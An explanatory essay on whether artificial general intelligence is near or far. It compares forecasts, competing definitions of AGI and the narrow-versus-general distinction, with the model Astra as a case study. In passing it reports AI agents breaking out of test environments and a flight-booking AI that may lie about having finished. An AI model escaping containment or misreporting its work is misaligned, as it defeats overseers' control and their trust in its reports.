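# Is AGI near or far? Whether the two sides disagree about the same facts, and how "narrow" and "general" shape the debate

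## Who says AGI is near, who says it is far, and what do they claim?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with roughly human-level ability across most intellectual tasks, though definitions differ and some researchers think the term has no useful meaning. Three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have each, in different words, made building it their goal. People who follow the field closely disagree about how far off it is. Some expect it within a year or two. Others think that it is decades away, that it is already here, or that its arrival can't be tied to a particular date.

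Most of the argument is about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. These models first learn to predict the next word in large amounts of text. Developers then train them further to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

### Where the term came from

The founders of AI in the 1950s hoped for machines that could think about anything. The AI that worked, decades later, was mostly narrow, meaning that it did one kind of task, such as playing chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could do nothing else of interest. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the term "AGI" as a reaction to projects like Deep Blue, by researchers who thought their colleagues had lost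 sight of the original goal. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Ben Goertzel, one of those researchers, recalls that in the 1990s anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was considered a "nutcase".

Goertzel and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, brought the phrase "artificial general intelligence" into use in 2002. According to Sun's *agi (disambiguation)*, Goertzel wanted a title for a book and a name for a small community. He loosely defined AGI as a system with some self-understanding, some control over itself, and the ability to solve varied problems in varied settings and learn to solve problems unknown to it at its creation. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, told Scientific American that the term was pejorative because it divided the field into people doing meaningful work and people wasting their time on games. Some of the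 work on games later helped advance other AI research.

A system's generality is separate from its level of ability. As Musser points out, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. People often conflate the two and use "AGI" to mean something cleverer than any human. A separate term, "strong AGI", is useful for the more demanding idea of AI that learns, adapts, acts alone and coordinates at least as well as top humans, and does so faster and more cheaply. Forecasts of sudden upheaval are usually about strong AGI or something close to it.

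### The near camp

The near camp expects AGI within about a decade or thinks it has already arrived. Its best-known document is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a scenario that describes a possible future period by period. It predicts that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. The scenario draws on trend extrapolation, war games and Daniel Kokotajlo's experience working at OpenAI.

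The year in the title *AI 2027* was its authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely for AGI to arrive. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI an even chance, were somewhat later because AGI might arrive very late but cannot arrive in the past. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 shortly before publication. Eli Lifland, another author, had a median of 2033 by July 2025 and 2035, about ten years away, by that November, according to the group's own record, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

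In 2026 the forecast dates moved closer again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reports that Kokotajlo moved his forecast for the "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would roughly prefer having only AI researchers to having the best human team in the world and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every task will exist before 2028.

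The main reason for the change was an estimate from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's staff think Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as it historically did, and guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues estimated a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4 percent chance. If the estimate is right, a result that surprising should change a forecast a lot. But METR's staff would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3, which is a wide range for an estimate that affects the forecast so much. Lifland and colleagues also have other methods that point to 2027 or 2028, mostly extrapolations of recent trends in how much AI helps with research.

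Company leaders have made similar predictions but have explained less of their reasoning. By April 2025 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, as Kokotajlo and colleagues noted. They have products to sell and money to raise, so their predictions seem to warrant some discount, though probably a modest one. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored the forecasts of the previous 18 months and found company leaders only a little too optimistic, while AI experts, the general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) had all expected too little progress. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders promised in six months took six to eighteen. Todd is not a neutral judge, having argued in 2025 for a significant chance of AGI by 2030,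 but the exercise also scored Todd's own forecasts and found them too slow.

Some of these leaders now speak of AGI in the present tense. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford had already claimed in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived, but for a different reason. They argued that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas still held this view in September 2026, when he explained his reasoning to Musser. He said that a language model trains on one task, as a chess engine does, but predicting the next word of any text takes knowledge of the world as well as grammar, so a system that masters this task also learns an open-ended set of others. In humans, brain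 damage can take away language and leave the ability to play chess and do arithmetic intact. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models' other abilities can't be separated from language in this way.

Two pioneers of AGI research are unconvinced. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first. Goertzel uses Astra and finds that he could do everything it does himself, only more slowly, and that it lacks a creative spark.

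### The far camp

The far camp is less uniform than its label suggests. Its members see current AI as a tool, but some expect AGI much later, some expect it never to arrive, and others don't expect it to be a definable event.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the most developed position in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also call normal. A new method has to become a product, people have to adopt it, and firms then have to reorganise around it, and there is a limit to how fast each step can happen. Their best example is electricity. For nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, electric dynamos had little effect on productivity statistics. The gains came when factory owners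 redesigned their buildings, and the work inside them, around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades in the same way, even if the underlying methods improve in sudden jumps.

Narayanan and Kapoor have repeatedly had to say that their view is not scepticism about AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and that in an ideal world "AI as Technology" would have been the better title. They count AI among the powerful technologies whose large social effects nobody foresees, but they object to treating it as something like a new species. Narayanan was still associated with this view in October 2026, when he discussed it on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

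Yann LeCun's claim is a technical one. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the neural networks that underlie today's AI, and was for years the chief AI scientist at Meta. By July 2026 he had left to build "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves, at a startup called AMI. He regards large language models as a dead end, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. A Chinese news item of 30 November, IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) (the title means "Yann LeCun: training AI on text alone can never reach human-level intelligence"), has the arithmetic behind one of his favourite arguments. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or word-sized pieces of text, at about three bytes each. That makes 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds up to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with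 about two megabytes a second coming in through the optic nerve:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

A small child has taken in as much data through sight alone as the model has from nearly all the public text on the internet.

The arithmetic is right, but its significance is unclear because it counts raw bytes. Each second of a child's visual input mostly repeats the one before, whereas text consists of things somebody thought worth writing down. The conclusion also applies only to training on text alone, and leading developers already train on images too. At most, the argument rules out one approach to human-level AI. It doesn't show how long it would take to develop a better one, which LeCun is trying to do.

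Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, has campaigned for nearly a decade for AI that manipulates explicit symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published the day Astra was released, Marcus (2026) calls it impressive and accepts reports that it is a genuine advance. He also feels vindicated, because Astra writes out compact symbolic models of unfamiliar environments while solving ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well AI copes with new, game-like puzzles. He denies that a high score on this test proves AGI, and expects Astra to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. As far as he knows, no AI has yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage bet on at the end of 2024. His position differs somewhat from the claim that current methods cannot reach AGI. If Astra has the ingredient that Marcus said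 was missing, the remaining question is how robust it is, which he calls the key question.

Others object to the idea of AGI itself. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) call AGI "a vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance, and say it lets executives take in billions while avoiding accountability. They are objecting to what talk of AGI does in politics and business, so no test score could answer them. The psychologist Alison Gopnik reaches a similar conclusion from studying children. She told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural", because cognitive abilities trade off against each other. For example, young children plan badly for the same reason that they learn fast and flexibly.

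Some critics think even "normal" is too favorable a label for AI. Watters (2026) rejects it in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education.

### Why "near" and "far" are loose labels

These people disagree about more than when AGI will arrive. LeCun is trying to build human-level AI, a project that Hanna and Bender think nobody should be organising society around. He and Marcus both doubt that language models suffice, but they disagree about danger. LeCun has "zero concerns" about recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments, and blames badly designed containment, as Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Marcus is closer to Kokotajlo on this point. He worries that Astra is harder to monitor than earlier systems and doubts that the world is ready for it.

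Narayanan and Kapoor are the hardest to place on the line between near and far, because their thesis contains no date for AGI. They say it would hold even if AI began improving its own capabilities, since many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI system. Agüera y Arcas, in the near camp, is also hard to place, because he thinks AGI has already arrived. If he is right about what the word means, AGI arrived and the economy carried on much as before, roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted.

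### Four things to disagree about

People may disagree about four separate things, and only some of these disputes could continue if everyone agreed completely about the technology.

- What a word means. Agüera y Arcas and Bach could agree about everything that today's language models can do and still disagree about whether to call them AGI.
- What people can observe now. One person may think that AI has made Anthropic's research 1.3 times as fast, and another that it has made it three times as fast.
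- What an observation is evidence for. Marcus accepts that Astra did very well on ARC-AGI-3 and denies that this shows AGI.
- What will follow. Suppose AI does start to automate AI research: Lifland and colleagues expect an explosion in capabilities soon afterwards, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and factories to change at about the usual speed.

The last of these need not involve a dispute about the present. A later joint essay describes how much *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* agree on.

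Two ideas from the theory of reasoning help with telling these apart. Take two neighbours who wonder whether the family across the road has gone on holiday. Both start out thinking it unlikely, at odds of one to three. Then both notice that the car is missing at night. The first neighbour reckons that the car would be missing with 90 percent probability if the family were away, and with 10 percent probability if they were at home. Dividing the first number by the second gives the likelihood ratio, here 9. It measures how strongly an observation favours a hypothesis, and it works by multiplication:

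odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

One to three, times 9, is three to one. The first neighbour is now 75 percent sure that the family has gone away.

The second neighbour believes that one of the parents works night shifts about half the time and drives to work, so the chance of the car being gone while the family is at home is, say, 50 percent. The likelihood ratio drops to 0.9 divided by 0.5, or 1.8, and the odds that the family is on holiday become 0.6 to one, a probability of about 38 percent. The neighbours saw the same empty driveway, mean the same thing by "on holiday" and started from the same odds, but the first now thinks the family is probably away and the second thinks it is probably at home.

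The neighbours disagree about whether the parent works nights, so arguing about the driveway wouldn't settle their dispute. The night shifts are their crux, which means that changing their mind about the shifts would also change their mind about the main question. If the first neighbour learned that the parent does work nights, their estimate would fall from 75 percent to 38.

When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay surged. They told new readers that anyone won over by the disappointment had possibly misunderstood the thesis, which concerns what happens between a capability and its effects on society. A weak new model was about as likely if the thesis was right as if it was wrong (a likelihood ratio of about 1), so it was little or no evidence either way.

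## Are the two sides only arguing about the word "AGI"?

The American philosopher William James gave a famous example of a verbal dispute, a disagreement that disappears once both sides stop using a contested word. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves round too, keeping the trunk between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He does if it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Separating the two senses ends the dispute without anyone learning anything new about the man or the squirrel.

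Separating senses is harder when nobody can define the word. David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), offers a test that works without definitions, which he calls the method of elimination:

1. Ban the contested word.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the two people still disagree about, and that is part of the original dispute. Roughly, this means that if they came to agree about the new sentence, either way, they would also agree about the old one.
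3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is about more than words. If there isn't, it is almost certainly verbal.

Two people who disagree about whether O.J. Simpson is a murderer can state their disagreement without the word "murderer", because they also disagree about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife. People who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet would find that harder without the word "planet", because they usually agree on the facts about Pluto.

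Chalmers allows an exception for words so basic that a language has no other way to state the issue, and "good" may be one. "AGI" is not such a word, since everyone who explains it does so in terms of tasks, jobs or learning. He also points out that the same sentence can be the subject of a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a factual dispute between another. There can also be merely verbal agreement, where two people accept the same sentence but mean different things by it. The AGI debate in September 2026 included all three.

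### The arrival claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. "I think it might be about this model," he said. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that OpenAI's official launch posts listed benchmark results and did not use the word "AGI".

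Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", without defining the term. Nvidia made the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra, and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

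Huang had also made the claim in March, that time with a definition. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. "I think it's now," Huang answered, adding that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable forever. Fortune (2026) noted that few AI researchers would accept this definition, because building one successful company might not take the full range of human mental skills. Huang also said that an AI could not run Nvidia, according to TechSpot (2026), and on a later earnings call he dismissed the AGI milestone as senseless.

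Without the word "AGI", Huang's September post claims only that something important has happened and that it took more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, which leaves almost nothing to check. His March claim leaves more to check, because whether an AI could build a billion-dollar company is a question of fact. Nobody has shown that one can. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, that the idea remains hypothetical until someone sees it happen.

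Others gave definitions, and their disagreements are smaller than they sound. Forrester, a research and consulting firm, agreed that AGI had arrived, based on a definition it published in August 2025. It defined AGI as software that pursues goals on its own in many domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building its own tools. According to Forrester, Astra clearly passes on tool-building but only just passes on learning, because it loses what it learns when a session ends. Collaboration is the weakest of the three, since Astra can't build up the shared understanding with a person that a colleague would over months.

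The non-profit ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle test, reached the opposite verdict. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reserves the term "AGI" for a system that could learn everything people can learn, and learn it just as efficiently. ARC Prize calls Astra's near-perfect result a major milestone but is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the test's puzzles have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world often has neither. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

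The dispute between Forrester and ARC Prize is almost entirely about the word "AGI". Forrester says Astra is AGI and ARC Prize says it isn't, but it is hard to find anything else about Astra that they disagree on. Both were impressed that it wrote its own software tools while playing unfamiliar games, and neither thinks it can yet learn everything a person can.

Forrester, Huang and Blaise Agüera y Arcas agree only in their wording. All three say that AGI is here, but Agüera y Arcas thinks it has been here since at least 2023, three years before Huang's announcement.

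Marcus's position is more complicated because he has been associated with two standards. He and 32 others co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which sets the bar at a well-educated adult. The other standard is his bet with Miles Brundage about ten tasks, one of which is writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Roytburg presents the ten tasks as a way to make the well-educated-adult standard concrete, but the bet came about ten months before the paper, and hardly any well-educated adults could write such a screenplay. Forrester complains that some of the tasks are closer to superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly everything) than to AGI. That complaint about the list seems fair, but it doesn't show that Astra can do what the average graduate can.

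Some of what Marcus says doesn't depend on the word "AGI". In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, an earlier piece about a Nature essay that said AGI was already here, Marcus objected that such claims confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. Whether an AI that does well on tests will also cope with unfamiliar situations outside them is a question about AI, and people can disagree about it without mentioning AGI.

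The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI, even though the models are astounding". He had spent three hours "babysitting" GPT-5.6 while it moved his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. His experience is evidence about reliability, though GPT-5.6 is the model before Astra.

### Astra by five definitions

Chalmers has a version of his test for arguments about what something really is. Each side's definition gets its own label, such as "AGI-1" and "AGI-2", and the two sides ask what they disagree about when they use these labels instead of "AGI". This test can be applied to Astra using the most commonly cited definitions of AGI.

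In its 2018 charter, OpenAI describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". News reports sometimes give a looser version, "systems generally smarter than humans", which is much harder to test.

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a series of levels instead of a single threshold. A general system is "emerging" if it does about as well as an unskilled human, or somewhat better, on a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills. It is "competent" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most of them. The three higher levels require reaching the 90th percentile of skilled adults, reaching the 99th, and outperforming everyone. Morris and her colleagues rated the ChatGPT of 2023 "emerging".

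Hendrycks and colleagues start from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. They score an AI on ten of its broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed, each worth 10 percent of the total. They count an AI that scores 100 percent as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning and retain what it learns.

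The fourth definition is strong AGI, and the fifth is the lowest stage of Forrester's scheme. The verdicts apply to the version of Astra that OpenAI released in September.

| Definition | What it takes | Is Astra AGI? | Does public evidence settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms humans, with high autonomy, at most economically valuable work | Probably not | Yes if physical work counts, otherwise no |
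| Morris and colleagues | "Emerging": about as good as an unskilled human, or somewhat better, on a wide range of mental tasks | Yes | Yes |
| Morris and colleagues | "Competent": at least the median skilled adult on most mental tasks | Perhaps | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100 percent across ten human mental abilities | Very probably not | Nearly |
| Strong AGI | At least equals top humans at virtually everything, faster and more cheaply | No | Yes |
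| Forrester, stage one | Effective in one domain under close supervision, with some learning and tool-building | Yes, barely | Mostly |

Strong AGI is the easiest case because it doesn't appear to have arrived. In August 2026, people at AI companies still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Even Lifland and colleagues, whose forecasts are among the shortest, still treated AI that beats top experts at virtually everything as a future event in November.

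The website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August, shortly before Astra came out, so Astra's score has to be estimated. If Astra got full marks for nine of the ten abilities but nothing for long-term memory storage, its total would be 90 percent, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that such a system would have a kind of amnesia. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an experimental feature that lets the model keep notes during long programming sessions and search through its earlier work. The feature is useful, and some people would call it memory, but Hendrycks and colleagues would probably not give it full marks, because they regard looking things up in a store of documents as a way of working around missing memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, concludes that a system can't meet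 this standard by excelling at some abilities, because it has to match a well-educated adult on the whole profile.

The exact total is less reliable than the profile. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their equal weights are one of many possible choices and that a single score can mislead.

The charter's definition is the hard one to apply, and it matters most for judging Brockman's claim. Read literally, "most economically valuable work" might include nursing, building and driving, and a chatbot plainly doesn't outperform people at those. If only work at a computer counts, the evidence is thinner than the number of benchmarks suggests. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, one of its tests of professional work, and 59.3 percent on another test, Agents' Last Exam. Without human scores on the same tasks, these results don't show whether Astra outperforms people,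 though they look low for a system that is supposed to. Scores also change fast. OpenAI's previous model, released in July, scored 18.1 percent on AutomationBench.

Forrester's overall definition of AGI refers to pursuing goals "across domains", but its first stage only requires a system to be effective within one domain, under close supervision. It is odd to call such a system general. Most of the verdicts in the table depend on choices about how much breadth to require and how much supervision to allow, and more facts about Astra would not change those choices.

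### What is left between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*

The dispute over whether AGI has arrived is largely about the word, with some real disagreement about reliability and what benchmarks show. The *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor disagree about more than the word, and the evidence for this is unusually good because the two sides have tried to find out whether their disagreement is real.

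At a workshop in July 2025, people from both sides spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. That November, they wrote a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft.

The essay does roughly what Chalmers recommends. It notes that people have used "strong AGI" in different senses, causing "substantial confusion", and replaces the term with the description "humans in the cloud", meaning AI as able as top humans. Using this description, the two sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until such systems exist, and that things will not be normal at all if someone develops and deploys them within the next decade.

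So neither side thinks that AI with all the abilities of the best humans would be no more transformative than the internet, or that today's chatbots are about to transform the economy without further advances. Much of the argument between their supporters is about these two claims, which the leading proponents on both sides reject.

But they still disagree about whether the "if" will come true. Without the words "AGI" or "strong AGI", the disagreement is over something like this:

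> Once AI can do all of AI research, it will soon lead to AI that can do virtually everything as well as the best humans, and this will probably happen within a decade.

The *AI 2027* team thought in November 2025 that this was more likely than not, and has since moved its forecasts much closer. Narayanan and Kapoor think it's wrong. They expect AI will have to learn many things from real-world use, which automated research can't speed up much.

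This sentence also passes the other half of Chalmers's test, because it is part of the original dispute. If Narayanan and Kapoor came to believe it, they would have to give up their view, since the joint essay says that in a world with strong AGI within a decade, their framework "has failed and/or is no longer useful". If the *AI 2027* team came to think that real-world experience determines the pace of AI progress, they would have little reason left to expect an explosion.

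The word "all" matters, though. Both sides accept that AI can automate parts of the research process, and that this speeds up the whole process only somewhat, because the parts that still need people limit its pace. Someone who says that AI "automates AI research" could mean part of it or all of it. Chalmers advises banning an ambiguous new phrase too, then trying to state the disagreement without it. *AI 2027* more or less does this by forecasting the "automated coder" and the "superhuman AI researcher" separately.

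The two sides may still be talking past each other on one point. Narayanan and Kapoor regard any kind of AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, whereas the *AI 2027* team usually talks about what a system could do. Two labels can separate these ideas. "Lab-AGI" is a system that could do virtually everything top humans can, even if nobody has yet put it to work, and "world-AGI" is one that does so in offices, hospitals and courts. The two sides still disagree once this distinction is made. The *AI 2027* team expects lab-AGI to come first and world-AGI to follow quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can build lab-AGI in a lab, for example by making language models larger, because the system would have to learn much of what it needs by doing the work.

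The essay also describes disagreements that don't depend on the word "AGI". Narayanan and Kapoor expect that humans will still outperform the best AI at many jobs in fifty years. None of the five would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029, since an AI that usually succeeds may sometimes get lost on a website and then lie about having finished. But the *AI 2027* team thinks someone will fix such flaws, plausibly within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor think it will take much longer.

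The *AI 2027* side also lists six objections to the other view in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Two are partly about concepts: whether "superintelligence" means anything, and whether it makes sense to set some risks apart as "speculative". The other four would remain even if both sides agreed on vocabulary. They are about how slowly advanced AI would spread, whether progress has strict speed limits, whether control can make AI safe without alignment (getting AI to share our aims), and how early to prepare.

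### Can a dispute about a word be worth having?

Arguing over the word "AGI" may not be a waste of time, since some philosophers would say that people who argue about a word are often arguing about something that matters. In *Metalinguistic Negotiation*, Sundell and Plunkett describe conversations in which the speakers don't contradict each other about the facts but negotiate how to use a word or which concept to use. The discussion in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) starts from a story by the philosopher R.M. Hare. A missionary lands on an island of cannibals who also use "good" to praise people, but apply it to very different people. It would be strange to tell the missionary and the cannibals that they merely speak different languages and have nothing to argue about.

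"AGI" isn't a term of praise in quite the same way, but it does affect what people do. Forrester tells its clients to write "competent AGI" on the whiteboard instead of "frontier model", because the new label should change what their planning meetings are about. Forrester is openly negotiating how the word is used, and recommends it partly for its effects. When Marcus objects to a takeover "by corporate fiat", he is disputing both what Huang said about Astra and Huang's authority to decide what "AGI" means. Chalmers accepts that such disputes can matter. People may have to decide what counts as "torture" even when they agree on what happened, because so much depends on the label. Courts also have to decide what the words in contracts mean, and OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft had a clause about AGI, so money depended on the meaning of the word.

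Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) that researchers should stop aiming for AGI altogether. They think the word creates an illusion of consensus, in which people seem to share a goal but want different things. In their view, it also makes a choice between values look technical, and lets researchers put off deciding what a system is for, since a general system will supposedly do everything. They would prefer a variety of more specific goals, chosen with help from more disciplines and more of the people AI affects.

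Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made a related complaint but draws a different conclusion. In January 2025 he told Bloomberg that AGI had "become a very sloppy term" and that people could apply it to any of OpenAI's five levels of progress (PYMNTS, *Sam Altman*, 2025). That August, after the launch of GPT-5, he told CNBC that it was "not a super useful term" (Newsio, 2025). *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) presents the August remark as a retreat, since Altman had written in January that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. But he had also called the term sloppy in January. He seems to have kept using a word he thought was vague, which is roughly what worries Blili-Hamelin and colleagues.

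Their case is strongest against AGI as a goal for a whole research field, and weaker against a group that says exactly what it is trying to build. If a company stopped using the word "AGI" and announced that it was building an automated AI researcher, its goal would be specific, and people who fear that goal would fear it just as much.

Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that negotiating over words is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. This fits the AGI case quite well. People can disagree about whether governments should prepare now for AI that can replace most office workers, or whether companies should spend hundreds of billions of dollars on general-purpose models rather than on tools for particular jobs, without saying "AGI", and they will usually do it more clearly. But a minister or an investor who hears that AGI has arrived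 may react to the word without asking for a definition, and then it makes a practical difference who gets to use it.

### Forecasts still need a definition

Someone checking whether a prediction of AGI came true can't drop the word "AGI", because the prediction contains it. Chalmers gives the example of a Monty Python sketch in which a man pays five pounds for an argument and complains that he is getting mere contradiction. Whether he gets what he paid for depends on what counts as an argument. Similarly, whether a forecast of AGI came true depends on what counts as AGI. By April 2025, the heads of three leading AI companies had all predicted AGI within five years. By Huang's standard, they were right less than eighteen months later, while by Marcus's, the predictions have not yet come true.

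The definition should also come before the event. Forrester deserves some credit for publishing its criteria a year before Astra, along with a forecast that stage one would arrive between 2026 and 2030. It then wrote that stage one had arrived "a year earlier than anybody thought remotely possible", which is hard to reconcile with a range that starts in 2026. Marcus and Brundage did better by listing tasks, so their bet can be settled without deciding what AGI means.

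Even a careful definition of AGI takes judgment to apply. Hendrycks and colleagues describe what an AI must be able to do and let people choose the best available tests. This makes it harder for a company to train its model for one particular exam, but it also means that two graders can give the same model different scores. Lifland and colleagues' milestones also require judgment, because they depend on which of two things a company would rather give up, and no company is likely to run that experiment. Booking a flight to Paris is a more modest milestone, but it is easy to check.

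## How does dividing AI into narrow and general shape the debate?

Dividing AI into narrow and general was easy when nearly all AI that worked was narrow. Today, "general" tends to suggest more than breadth. People may take it to mean that a system is about as able as a person or that it acts on its own, but an AI could do many kinds of task without either being true.

### Breadth and skill

The levels that Morris and colleagues proposed are the rows of a grid that keeps breadth and skill apart. Its columns separate narrow systems from general ones. These are some of the examples from September 2023:

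| Level of skill | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Calculator | People doing small online jobs through Amazon's Mechanical Turk |
| Emerging | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| Expert | Grammarly | None yet |
| Virtuoso | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| Superhuman | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins and Stockfish plays chess. Morris and colleagues don't count the calculator as AI at all.

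The best narrow systems were four rows above the best general ones in the grid. So one person, talking about narrow systems, could truthfully say that superhuman AI had existed for years without upsetting the economy, and another, talking about general systems, could truthfully say that AI had only just become general.

A general system's rating depends on the minimum it achieves across most tasks, so its best results don't raise it. Suppose a test had 100 tasks, and a "competent" system had to match the median skilled adult on 90 of them. An AI that beat 99 percent of skilled adults on 70 tasks but only 20 percent of them on the other 30 would still be "emerging". Making it even better at the 70 would change nothing. (The figure of 90 is only an illustration. Morris and colleagues expect the right share to be very high but below 100 percent, and leave it open.)

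This matters because the abilities of language models are very uneven, or "jagged". In 2023, Morris and colleagues thought chatbots were competent at short essays and simple programming but only emerging at mathematics. When Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 in 2025, its abilities were still jagged, but mathematics was no longer a weak spot.

One weakness of the grid is that it has six levels of skill but only two of breadth. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes five levels of generality instead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of ways to classify and test such systems, compares the two schemes: Morris and colleagues grade how well a system performs, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade how many tasks it masters and how varied they are. An AI that could do everything a paralegal does, and nothing else, would be hard to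 place in either of the grid's columns, but it could go somewhere in the middle of a five-level scale.

Nobody can yet place a system on the grid with much precision, either. Morris and colleagues did not offer a test, because they thought choosing the tasks would be immensely complex and should involve people from many fields. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on their work, still finds that existing tests miss parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people.

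### A ladder with no border

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe generality as a ladder, where each rung reduces the effort it takes to get a computer to do something new. The earliest machines needed new hardware for each new task. Programmable computers needed only a new program, and machine learning replaced much of the programming with collecting examples. Users can often get a modern language model to do a new task just by asking for it.

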